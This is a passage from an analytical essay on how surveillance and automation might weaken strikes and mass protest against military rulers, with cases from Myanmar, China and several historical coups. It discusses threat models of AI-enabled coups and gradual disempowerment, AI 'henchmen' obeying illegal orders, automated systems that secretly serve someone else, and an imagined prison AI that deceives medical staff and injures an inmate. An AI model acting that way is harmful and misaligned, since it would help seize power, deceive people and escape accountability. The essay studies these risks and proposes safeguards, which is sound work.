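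Police search these records with a tool that Myanmar's media call the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). Officials had been checking travellers against the national database at passport offices and airports since at least 2023, and had caught many striking civil servants trying to leave the country. In March 2025 police began similar checks at highway checkpoints.

Frontier describes one of these checks through a medical student it calls Mee Mee, who had left her studies to join the strike movement. On 2 May 2025 her bus stopped near Mawlamyine, in the south-east. The driver's assistant collected the passengers' identity cards, and a policeman at a table typed details from the cards into a tablet. He checked only young men and women from regions where the resistance was strong, because checking everyone would have taken too long. The police let the bus continue with Mee Mee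 aboard.

When the tablet shows that a traveller is wanted, officers still have to take him off the bus, guard him and find him a cell. People also decide whom to put on the list and whom to check.

Sources disagree about how much AI the system uses. Human Rights Myanmar says it can identify people from their faces alone, and Mint and Bamrungchok mention reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints. Frontier's sources said officials were looking up personal details in the database by hand. Practice may differ between checkpoints, but Frontier's account is closer to what travellers saw in the spring of 2025. If Frontier is right, much of what people call AI surveillance in Myanmar was a searchable list of wanted people at the time.

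### How many people it catches, and how often it errs

The best-known figure for the system's results is 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. Human Rights Myanmar presents these as the result of face matches across the country. Frontier, citing the local outlet Eleven Media, reports that the arrests were all in Mandalay Region and that those arrested included common criminals and alleged deserters. Neither account gives the number of travellers the police checked, how many they arrested by mistake, or how many of those arrested they would have caught without the system.

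The Spring Revolution Database, a group that documents the junta's crimes, claims that the system holds data on about 50,000 targeted people (Mizzima, 2026). If so, the list covers only a fraction of the hundreds of thousands of civil servants who went on strike. One of them, a teacher in Yangon, paid a broker 70,000 kyat (about $16) to look up his status and learned that his record did not mention the strike. Such brokers depend on officials who will search the database for them. BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* reports that, according to residents, the checks have also led to more extortion. The junta therefore needs the people who use the system to be honest as well as obedient.

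Face recognition produces more false alarms as the list of wanted people grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If it checks each traveller against 50,000 wanted faces, an innocent traveller has about a 5 percent chance of a false match, and a checkpoint that scans 1,000 innocent travellers will get about 50 false alarms. Human Rights Myanmar fears that the system used in Myanmar makes more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities, because its developers may have trained it mostly on the faces of men from the Bamar majority, but the group offers no test results.

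Typing in an identity number avoids this problem, but the search still depends on how accurate and complete the records are. A man in the Ayeyarwady delta could not replace a lost identity card because staff found no number in the database for his grandfather, who had died in 1956.

Surveillance errors restrain a junta less than they restrain a police force that answers to courts, because a junta can detain the wrong people without having to explain itself. The errors still waste officers' time, and they can weaken deterrence, because people who expect to be arrested whatever they do have less reason to stay away from a protest.

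### Finding people after a protest

Phone records can expose organisers who hide their identities. A call log shows which numbers a person rang and when, and location data show roughly where the phone was, so one known activist's records can lead police to the rest of a group. Records like these could have identified the leaders of the Sudanese coalition of 2019, which kept their names secret.

Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, ran a mobile network in Myanmar for almost a decade. Norwegian police say that its subsidiary repeatedly gave the junta records of its customers' phone traffic between the coup and the subsidiary's sale, which was completed on 25 March 2022. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA* says that at least 1,253 phone numbers were involved and that the parent company explicitly recommended complying with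 some of the junta's requests.

Justice For Myanmar, a covert activist group, accuses Telenor of a role in the executions of two prominent opponents of the junta, Ko Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw, in July 2022. It is harder to show that Telenor's data led soldiers to either man. According to Sharing4Good's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale*, the Norwegian body that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies thought it "probable" that the data could have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the military identify opponents. But the body did not investigate individual cases, and the army also had informers and prisoners to question.

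Justice For Myanmar and the Norwegian branch of the International Commission of Jurists took their evidence to the police in December 2024 and October 2025. Hallam (2026) reports in *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data* that in April 2026 a Swedish non-profit filed a class action on behalf of the customers. On 15 September 2026, Norway's criminal police and security service searched Telenor's headquarters outside Oslo. They suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity and of breaking sanctions by including surveillance equipment in the sale without a permit, according to Dagens PS's *Husrannsakan hos telejätten*.

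Telenor is formally a suspect, but it says no individual is under investigation. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, the company says that employees who disobeyed the junta risked prison, torture or death, and that it had no real choice. The accusations concern ordinary call records, which a clerk can read. AI could sort such records faster, but the junta first had to get a company to hand them over.

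Russian police have used cameras to find a lone protester. In August 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It accepted that police had used face recognition, which the Russian government had not expressly denied.

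Officers tracked Glukhin down over a solo protest that had blocked nothing. His case is weak evidence of how the same police would cope with 100,000 people, since they would have to arrest and hold everyone the cameras identified.

### Watching the internet and shutting it down

Besides identifying people, Myanmar's junta has tried to stop them from organising online. In May 2024 it began to block virtual private networks, which people use to hide their browsing and get round bans on websites. Human Rights Myanmar says some four million social media interactions disappeared in the first few months, and more than 300 large Facebook pages lost about 30 percent of their engagement. This is some of the clearest evidence that online repression changed people's behaviour, but it does not distinguish people who were afraid to post from those who could not connect.

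Justice For Myanmar found that a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, had supplied Myanmar with a commercial version of China's internet filter. Mint and Bamrungchok say officials can use it to monitor and locate the country's 33.4 million internet users in real time. That figure is the number of people the equipment could track, and someone still has to choose which of them to pursue.

Counts of the resulting arrests conflict. The research group ACLED, citing the military's own data, says the authorities detained more than 20,000 people over online content between 2024 and May 2026, according to Outlook India's *Myanmar's Military Intensifies Civilian Attacks Under New Leadership*. The Assistance Association for Political Prisoners counted 30,426 political arrests of all kinds in the five years after the coup, and Mint and Bamrungchok say hundreds of these were solely for online activity. The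 military's total may include brief detentions that the association did not learn of, or the military may have exaggerated it to frighten people.

The junta has also imposed long internet blackouts in more than 130 of the country's 330 townships. A blackout makes it harder to call a protest or send out video of a shooting, but it also hinders surveillance. People who cannot get online leave no posts to read, and police at a checkpoint without a connection cannot search a central database. A blackout also cuts off shops, banks and government offices. The shutdown in Sudan in June 2019 did not prevent a general strike.

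### Whether police AI reduces unrest

Arrest counts cannot show whether surveillance prevents protest. The best evidence on that comes from China, where Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied police purchases of face recognition. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between face-recognition companies and police or other security agencies. In one, signed in Heilongjiang province on 29 August 2018, a company agreed to supply a city's police with a system covering at least 30 million people. They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that a global news database recorded in China between 2014 and 2020.

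Directly comparing places with more and less police AI would be misleading. Unrest leads police to buy AI, so the AI could appear to have caused the unrest that prompted its purchase. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Beraja and colleagues got round this problem with the weather. Rain, thunder and visibility affect whether people gather, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and the police cannot control them. The study asked whether weather that favours unrest led to less of it in places where police had already bought more AI. Leaving out the terms that allow for lasting differences between places and for changes over time, the model is:

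unrest = a × (police AI) + b × (favourable weather) + c × (police AI × favourable weather)

With everything measured in standard deviations, b is about 0.92 and c about −0.23, so one standard deviation more police AI lowers the effect of favourable weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The reduction was more than half where police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the software, but cameras alone did not produce it.

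The estimate of a is close to zero, so police AI made almost no difference in average weather, and the result does not mean that AI reduced all unrest by a quarter. The estimate of c is imprecise. It is just under two standard errors from zero and is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. It becomes slightly firmer when the model controls for local income, population and government revenue.

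Police forces controlled their AI purchases but not the weather, so those that bought AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. Two findings by Beraja and colleagues weaken this concern. AI bought by bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so a local government's general enthusiasm for technology probably does not explain the result. The result also hardly changed when they allowed for past police hiring. But police may have recruited informers or threatened organisers in the same months, and contracts would not record that.

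Most of the recorded events behind this result were also local, and none threatened to bring down the government. People who stay home because of a thunderstorm are probably easier to deter than people who returned to a Bangkok avenue after soldiers had fired on them. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

The study also covers only systems that police bought before language models could read messages in bulk. The effect could be larger today, though protesters have also had time to adapt. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare six more recent or better-documented systems, including Sfera in Russia and others in China, Israel and three democracies. They find that states repeatedly use administrative data for policing and political punishment, as Myanmar has done, but their comparison is qualitative and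 does not estimate any effect on unrest. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, writes that the evidence suggests such systems effectively suppress political unrest. The Chinese result supports a narrower claim, that face recognition can prevent some small, local protests.

### Helping officers and replacing them

The Chinese study also contains one piece of evidence on whether AI replaces police officers. A year after a police force bought AI, it was hiring significantly fewer people, and more of its recruits were desk officers rather than patrol officers. Beraja and colleagues think the software did some of the patrol officers' work but created a need for skilled staff to analyse its output.

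This saves labour, which could matter to a ruler who fears defection, because he can choose a smaller force more carefully. But the finding concerns recruitment, which may have fallen partly because money went to equipment. It does not show that any force got rid of existing officers or could disperse a crowd with fewer of them.

Officers in Myanmar and Moscow still made the arrests, and in Myanmar they also chose which passengers to check. More successful searches may add to their work, since each additional prisoner needs guards, food and a cell. The rulers in the six historical cases faced their greatest danger when they had to send armed men against a crowd or keep ministries and banks running during a strike. Face recognition and call logs can help a government arrest the organisers, but they cannot disperse the crowd or do the strikers' work.

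## The argument that AI would end this leverage

Surveillance helps a ruler find his opponents, but some writers expect AI to also do the work of the people he depends on. Like Sharp, they assume that rulers give way to strikes and protest because they need other people to govern, fight and produce. They add that AI and robots will be able to do the jobs of officials, police, soldiers and most workers, and will obey whoever controls them. If so, refusing to cooperate will do a ruler little harm, and he can ignore it.

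*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues briefly that even dictators now need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI that followed their commands performed the state's main functions. Three other works from the first months of 2025 develop the idea at length, but differ on who would gain power and whether anyone would have to plan it.

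### Three versions of the argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes a deliberate seizure of power. A head of state or a general might equip the army with robots that obey him even when his orders are illegal, and use them to take control. He could then replace striking workers with AI, and eventually replace even his own supporters. The report assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and can run robots capable of doing any soldier's or labourer's job. It says this is far beyond the AI of April 2025, but that many researchers think it plausible within five or ten years.

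The second version of the argument does not require anyone to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect governments to adopt AI because rival states do and because it costs less than employing officials. A state now has to consider its citizens because they pay taxes, serve in police forces and armies that can refuse orders, and staff the courts and offices that apply the law. The state depends on them less in each of these ways as AI takes over their work. Protest becomes less effective because the government needs less cooperation and because it can predict unrest and stop it early. But politicians may also lose influence to systems they no longer understand. Evidence that AI would refuse a dictator's orders would therefore not refute this version.

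Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which can neglect its taxpayers because it lives on oil revenue or similar income. Myanmar's gas exports, which continued throughout the tax boycott, show how well such income can protect a ruler. But the comparison covers only money, because rentier rulers still need soldiers. Their history therefore offers little evidence about what happens when machines do the soldiers' work.

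Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered them personally and disrupted industry. AI and humanoid robots would reduce both threats. Elites would also no longer need a healthy, educated workforce, and could undo public schooling, healthcare and pensions. Carvalho adds that surveillance would suppress dissent while AI-generated virtual worlds kept people distracted. He presents this as a worst case with a low probability. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he describes a gradual process without a conspiracy, but in his version a small human elite ends up in control.

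Carvalho's history is open to dispute. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews research on the rise of democracy and doubts that fear of revolution was the main reason rulers shared power. He gives more weight to their need for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers. If he is right, automation could weaken democracy even if robots are never used against crowds, and he considers automating work a greater threat than automating armies. But both writers are explaining bargains that took decades. A junta facing a general strike has to decide within days, and it may care much more about whether its troops will shoot than about the supply of educated workers.

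### An example with invented numbers

Work and force can both matter to a ruler's decision, and a simple calculation shows how they combine. Suppose that a ruler facing a strike stays in office only if

B > S + R + (q × D)

B is what keeping office is worth to the ruler compared with leaving. S is what he loses from the strike, and R is his loss from repressing it. q is the chance that his troops refuse to shoot, and D is what he would lose if they refused.

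These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Let B be 100, S 60, R 10, q 0.3 and D 200. His expected loss from refusal is 0.3 × 200, or 60, so his total losses are 60 + 10 + 60, or 130. This is more than B, so he steps down. Now suppose AI workers reduce the strike losses to 10, or machines reduce the chance of refusal to 0.03, or both.

| What the ruler automates | Strike losses | Repression | Risk of refusal | Total | Stays if B = 100? | Stays if B = 70? |
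|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 10 | 60 | 130 | No | No |
| Work | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80 | Yes | No |
| Force | 60 | 10 | 6 | 76 | Yes | No |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 | Yes | Yes |

When office is worth 100 to the ruler, automating either work or force is enough for him to stay. If office is worth only 70, perhaps because someone has offered him a comfortable exile, he stays only if he automates both. If he automated only work, a strike would do him no harm, but he would still lose 70 from repression and the risk of refusal, so he would gain nothing by staying.

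He also does not have to automate everything. With B at 100, he stays if strike losses fall from 60 to just under 30, or if the chance of refusal falls from 30 percent to just under 15, so halving his dependence on either workers or soldiers is about enough. The threshold depends on these numbers, and a ruler who is already close to surviving may need to automate only a little.

Automation could also create more opponents. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because it will leave them with more redundant and disaffected citizens. If mass unemployment raises the cost of repression in the example from 10 to 35, a ruler who has automated only work faces costs of 105 and has to leave even when office is worth 100. If he has also automated force, his costs are 51 and he stays at either value of B. The objection is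 therefore much stronger while the police and the army are still human.

The calculation ignores the effect of strikes on soldiers, who can become more likely to refuse orders when their friends and relatives join. Reducing the harm from strikes may therefore also reduce the risk that soldiers refuse. It also leaves out the cost of the machines. Most importantly, the calculation seems to assume that the ruler decides alone, but in several of the six cases other people decided for him.

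### The six cases with machines in place of people

Automated administration would have made the most difference in Germany in 1920. If software had drafted Kapp's decrees, sent them to the provinces and paid the troops, the officials' refusal would have done much less damage. Brecht could not have hindered the Chancellery by taking its stamps, though changing the passwords might have had a similar effect. But Kapp would have had to take control of the system within hours, while ministers in Stuttgart tried to lock him out. Automation gives more protection to a ruler who has spent years choosing the system and its operators than to one who has just seized power.

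Replacing a few thousand officials with AI could have changed the outcome even with 12 million people on strike. The general strike would still have stopped the trains and power stations unless machines ran those too. But Lüttwitz's commanders abandoned him partly because they could see that his side was not governing. If orders and salaries had kept arriving, some of the officers who were waiting to see who would win might have joined him.

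In El Salvador in 1944, AI could have done the work of absent government clerks and bank staff. It would have been less useful against the owners of shops and banks, who closed their businesses and paid their employees to stay home, because an owner can close a shop even if robots staff it. Replacing employees with AI takes away their leverage, but it may increase the leverage of owners, who no longer need their staff to agree to close. To keep the businesses open, Martínez would have had to seize them or threaten their owners.

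Whether obedient machines would have kept Martínez in office depends on why he refused to let troops fire on the crowds. If he doubted that his men would shoot, machines would have solved that problem. If he did not want another massacre, or was unwilling to order one without his ministers' support, machines would have made no difference.

The troops in Greece, Thailand and Myanmar fired as ordered, so machines would have changed less there. A tank broke down the gate of the Athens Polytechnic, and a robot could have done no better. In Greece, machines would have had a bigger effect on the coup eight days later. Ioannidis could not have turned army units against Papadopoulos if Papadopoulos alone had controlled the army's weapons, but the coup would have been even easier if the military police had run the system.

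This may explain why writers disagree about AI and coups. Von Knebel thinks AI could make coups against autocrats less likely by giving autocrats a military advantage, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, because insiders or hackers might take over the machines. Both effects are possible, and an officer who wanted power would have good reason to seek command of the unit that maintains the machines.

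In Bangkok, machines could have kept shooting without rest, and Suchinda would not have had to decide whether to replace the capital's garrison. But the king could still have intervened, and the parties behind Suchinda could still have governed without him. People might still have returned to the streets, unless the machines had killed so many that nobody dared.

When civil servants went on strike in Myanmar, Min Aung Hlaing replaced them with other people and stayed in power. AI could have helped him bill electricity customers and process bank payments within weeks, which took him much longer without it. It could have done less for hospitals, which need people at the bedside. With AI, the strike would have done less damage to the state, the strikers would have suffered about as much, and he would still have stayed in power.

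Automated force would have made the most difference in Sudan in April 2019, because it would have removed the commanders' fear that the lower ranks would not kill on the scale Bashir wanted. Bashir might then have cleared the sit-in and kept power for a while, if he controlled the machines himself. The generals who replaced his bodyguards and cut off his telephone would presumably have tried to take control of the machines too.

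By June, Sudan's generals already had a force that would shoot protesters, the RSF, but they still needed civilians in order to govern. AI might have done the officials' work, but it could not have lent the generals money or persuaded other governments to recognise them.

These reruns suggest that the argument's first premise is too narrow. Rulers need people's labour, but they also need allies who support them in other ways, such as the Thai king or Bashir's Gulf patrons. Forethought expects that a ruler will be able to replace his accomplices with AI. AI might replace a minister or a police chief, but it would not replace a foreign creditor.

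### How much governments have automated

As of October 2026, no government is known to have replaced most of its officials, police or soldiers with machines. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military AI only followed instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping it within the law, and that there were too few autonomous weapons for anyone to stage a coup by hacking them. AI has improved quickly since then, so an assessment from early 2025 is a poor guide to what it can do now. Even where AI can do officials' tasks, a government would still have to buy the system, connect it to old records and trust it with payments before it could take over a ministry.

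AI will probably replace desk work first. Carvalho treats automating mental rather than physical tasks as a distinctive feature of AI, and much of what officials do is reading, writing and deciding. Clerks and central bankers are therefore more likely than railwaymen or nurses to lose the leverage they have from refusing to work. A ruler may also be able to automate his ministries while he still needs people to guard them.

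The best-documented AI policing systems, such as those in Myanmar and China, assist officers rather than replace them. Weapons appear to be becoming more autonomous, but how far this has gone is less clear. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a post on an online forum, cites Replicator, an American defence programme set up to field thousands of autonomous systems, but acknowledges that such forces would still need supplies, maintenance and organisation. Drones can watch a crowd or attack it from the air, but replacing the people who search houses and guard prisoners would require machines that can do that work on the ground.

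Such machines may cost too much for many military rulers. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate by Todd that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 after companies scale up production. A working month of 176 hours would then cost less than $176, down from about $3,170. In 2021, Myanmar's opposition was trying to support strikers on $35 to $70 a month. Where people will work for very little, a ruler has less reason to buy robots to save wages, though he might pay much more for obedience. Forethought also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

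Automation may help a ruler long before machines can replace everyone. In the Mandalay electricity office where only four of 97 employees stayed at work, each of the four would have had to do the work of about 24 people to keep the office running normally, which they could not do. With meters that sent in readings automatically and software that sent the bills, they might have managed most of the work. The same strike by 93 people would then have done the junta far less harm.

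The leverage of noncooperation therefore depends on whether the number of people a ruler needs falls below the number who will stay loyal. A ruler who needs half his civil service has to win over or frighten many waverers, while one who needs a twentieth can rely on committed supporters, whom he can vet and pay well. The same is true of soldiers. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other units from intervening, so a plotter would not have to automate the whole army.

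Kapp's coup shows why those few battalions may not be enough, since his 5,000 armed men occupied Berlin but could not run Germany. A partly automated army makes it easier to seize power, but a ruler also needs an administration and an economy that keep working afterwards. A small loyal force combined with automated ministries would be much more dangerous than either alone.

It is also uncertain whether automation would pay for itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce much of a country's income and therefore much of its tax revenue, which would free the state from relying on human taxpayers. Carvalho is more doubtful, because governments would lose income tax just as unemployed people needed more support, and countries outside the United States would struggle to tax the American companies that supplied the AI. He also thinks those companies could cut off a country's access to their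 systems, which would be equivalent to a national strike. A junta that rented AI from abroad to run its administration might therefore come to depend on a foreign supplier instead of its own clerks. Carvalho notes that this problem would shrink if advanced AI became cheap enough for any country to run its own.

### Conflict before automation is complete

Even if rulers could eventually do without most people, those people might fight back first. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual decline treat the public as onlookers. He examines one by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms from AI accumulating until society collapses. In both, he says, each change reinforces the next and nothing counteracts them. Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt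 because they assume that automated security forces will contain it.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People whose jobs AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may organise more easily. He points to hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt the data that companies use to train AI, and strikes in the creative industries. He accepts that none of this is yet large enough to stop AI spreading, but he thinks people may react so strongly to the AI they expect that they change its course before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

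This is a fair criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. They do ask why people would not notice the process and stop it, and answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. That explains why elections might fail to stop it, but does little to explain why a general strike would fail. Jedlička does not discuss Forethought or Carvalho, but his point also applies to Carvalho, since putting most people out of work would give them a strong reason to revolt. It applies less to a sudden coup, which could be over before a movement had formed.

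His examples are less encouraging than his argument. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and incomes depend on AI, opposing those who have lost theirs. A ruler could recruit the people he still needed from such a bloc.

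As AI takes over more work, more people have a reason to resist, but each of them has less work to withhold. The lawyers, bank staff and officials who shut down San Salvador in 1944 could do so because they still had jobs to leave. People who have already lost their jobs can march but cannot strike, so conflict that begins after mass redundancies will consist mostly of street protest. To use their full leverage, people would have to strike while their employers and governments still depended on them, over a danger that many would consider remote.

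Supporters of the substitution argument can reply to Jedlička that partial automation may be enough, and the worked example gives this some support. A ruler does not have to wait for robot armies if software has already halved the damage a strike can do. But the reply depends on how close he already is to surviving. When office was worth 70 in the example, no amount of automated work saved him, and the outcome still depended on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. A revolt that came before the army was automated could succeed even against a largely automated civil service.

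People living under a junta may have little chance to resist automation. Myanmar's generals inherited face-recognition cameras from the elected government they overthrew. If the same happens with automated ministries and police, people's chance to object will come earlier, under a government most of them trust, when they have the least reason to think about who might control the system next.

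## What leverage a population would keep

A ruler who had automated most of his ministries and police would still need people to repair the machines, decide what they do and supply the technology behind them. He may also need the public's money. How much this dependence helps an unarmed population depends on whether ordinary citizens can influence the people he still needs.

### The last essential workers

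AI systems need electricity, working computers and spare parts. Until robots can handle all of that, a government that has automated its offices will depend on power-station staff, data-centre technicians, repair crews and drivers. Each of them would matter more than a clerk did in 1920. If the tax office, the police files and the army's payroll all run on the same computers, the people who maintain those computers can affect all three.

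But only these workers would hold the leverage, not the public as a whole. Myanmar's civil servants could decide for themselves to stop work. If a few thousand technicians do the essential jobs, everyone else can only try to persuade them to stop, and the ruler can offer them more to continue. Suppose he has replaced a civil service of 400,000 and now needs 4,000 technicians. With a tenth of the old payroll, he could pay each of them ten times the average civil servant's salary.

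Force also works better on a small group. Cuban troops made some strikers work at gunpoint in 1935. That is hard to do to a whole country, but an army could guard 4,000 people day and night. It could house their families in military compounds, as Myanmar's army does with its soldiers' families, or hire foreigners with no relatives in the country. Coercion is limited because a guard can see that an engineer is at his desk but may not be able to tell whether he is doing the job properly. But equipment in good order keeps running for a while without its usual staff, which gives a ruler time to find replacements.

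Myanmar's gas crews are the closest thing to a test, and they kept working through the 2021 strike. People in such a strong position can also bargain for themselves, accepting higher pay in return for loyalty. They would be more likely to act for the public if they belonged to a union that included other workers, but a junta can ban such unions in advance, as Thailand's generals did.

### Suppliers abroad

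Most military rulers could not make advanced chips or train leading AI models, so they would depend on foreign companies, which could refuse to serve them. How much a refusal hurts depends on what the ruler has already bought. A company that runs AI for him on its own servers can cut him off almost at once. A chip maker can only refuse to sell him more, because the chips he has will keep working. If he has copied a model onto his own computers, its developer can do very little.

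A dispute over such a refusal took place in the United States, under an elected government. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI soon announced an agreement with the department that it said contained similar limits.

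Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the conflict brought autonomous weapons and surveillance to the attention of Congress. But the American government could still get AI after the refusal, because other companies were willing to supply it. Suppliers may also not know when to refuse. According to Forethought, government contracts often forbid a company to keep any data, so it cannot check what officials do with its models.

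Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from more than one company, in case one of them has built systems that secretly serve somebody else. This is sound advice for a democracy worried about a hidden plot, but it makes refusal by a single company less effective, because a government with several suppliers can replace any that refuses an abusive order.

A supplier's own government can stop it from supplying a ruler by banning exports. The leverage then belongs to foreign politicians, who will use it for their own reasons. Saudi Arabia and the UAE approved Bashir's removal and then financed the generals who replaced him. Russia and China kept selling weapons to Myanmar's army. A ruler can also pressure a company that has staff in his country, as Telenor said the junta did in Myanmar.

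The companies' employees might have more influence. Forethought suggests that machine-learning researchers form a coalition, pledge not to support certain government uses of AI, and enforce the pledge with boycotts. Employers pay these researchers very high salaries, which suggests they would be hard to replace. The model for the coalition is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945 and which supported the 1946 law placing atomic energy under civilian control. This is the kind of noncooperation Sharp thought most damaging, by a few people with rare skills. Their leverage may not last, since Forethought expects AI companies to automate AI research. The researchers are also unlikely to live in the country whose ruler uses their work.

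### The people who give the orders

Even a ruler who insisted that the machines take orders from him alone could not direct every province himself, and he would probably have to let ministers, commanders and technical staff control parts of the system. Protest could still divide these people, who might have relatives in the crowd, fear a trial or expect the ruler to lose. Similar considerations affected the ministers who abandoned Martínez and the security committee that arrested Bashir.

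Automation would leave far fewer people able to refuse orders. During South Korea's 2024 martial-law crisis, various commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. If machines had replaced their units, the president might have needed only one officer to pass on the order. That officer might also have been sitting at a screen far from the crowd, where protesters could not have appealed to him as others did to soldiers in Athens and Khartoum.

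Forethought therefore proposes limiting how much autonomous force one person can command and requiring several people to authorise its use. Suppose ten officers must all approve an attack on a crowd, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent, compared with 20 percent if a single officer decides. If the ruler fills the ten posts with loyalists who each have a 2 percent chance of refusing, the figure falls to about 18 percent. The rule therefore protects the public much better if somebody other than the ruler appoints the officers.

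Officers who turn against a ruler may keep his machines. Ioannidis needed tank crews to remove Papadopoulos and then had to keep other officers on his side. A successor who took over an automated army would have fewer people to satisfy. Dividing the commanders can remove a ruler, but unless a civilian organisation is ready to take office, the change is likely to stop at the first step of the outcome scale, as it did in El Salvador and Sudan.

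### Taxpayers, customers and depositors

People can withhold money as well as work, as the electricity boycott in Myanmar showed. The damage depends on how much of the ruler's income they provide. If households provide 80 percent of government revenue and half of them stop paying, the government loses 40 percent of its revenue. If AI-run businesses provide most of the revenue and households only 10 percent, the same boycott costs the government 5 percent.

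Ownership of those businesses would then matter a great deal. If the army owned them, its income would be like Myanmar's revenue from gas exports, which the public could not interrupt. If private investors did, a few dozen of them could withhold more tax than millions of households could. They would have some of the influence that San Salvador's bankers and shopkeepers had in 1944, but the ruler could seize their companies or offer them a share of power.

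Customers can put pressure on a business only if it sells to them. A boycott would hurt an AI-run supermarket chain, but would hardly affect a mine that exports its output or a software company that works for the army. Depositors can strain banks by withdrawing their savings, though banks can limit withdrawals, as Myanmar's did. People who had lost their wages to automation would also have less money to withdraw.

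The dependence could even reverse. If AI took many people's jobs and they lived on government payments, a ruler could stop an opponent's income, much as Myanmar's crews cut off electricity one household at a time. This would probably take years, because most economies would still rely on wages and household spending long after AI had entered government offices. Refusing to pay may therefore remain useful for longer than a strike by clerks, especially in poorer countries where automation is slow.

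### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace officials, designers could try to give the machines the officials' ability to refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this for AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. An agent would work for its user but refuse to break the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and warn that a head of state who wanted to become a dictator would find henchmen much easier to use than soldiers and officials. The idea borrows from the law on human agents, under which a person who acts for somebody else must still obey the law himself (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

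Human officials also obey the law partly because they fear punishment, which would not deter a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system running the prison did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to prevent such acts by design rather than rely on lawsuits afterwards.

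An AI agent that is meant to follow the law must first work out what the law is. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into computer code, but current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. The agent could predict how a court would rule and act accordingly. It would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge or getting a pardon, since neither makes an act legal. Prediction also works poorly for the many limits on presidents and ministers that never come before a court.

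O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the requirement. The government could test agents and deploy only those that reach a minimum score, and courts could cancel orders issued by an AI henchman. Chip makers could also build hardware that runs only certified agents, much as Apple controls which apps people can install on an iPhone.

Forethought also proposes recording everything government AI does and automatically warning courts or legislative committees when it behaves suspiciously. This could make some abuses easier to detect, because AI systems can produce written records of their reasoning, while officials can agree on something in person without leaving a record. The records help only if somebody outside the ruler's control can read them.

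Such a system could have been very effective against Kapp. If it had recognised only the constitutional government in Stuttgart, it would presumably have refused to serve him, as the officials did, even after soldiers occupied the building.

### How a ruler could get round it

A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law the system follows. Two weeks after the 2021 coup, Myanmar's junta made it a crime to hinder civil servants in their work. Whether a law-following system would have enforced that decree depends on whether its designers had told it to accept laws made by people who seized power. Hitler is a harder case because he was lawfully appointed chancellor in 1933, so a system that checked only whether he held office legally would have obeyed him.

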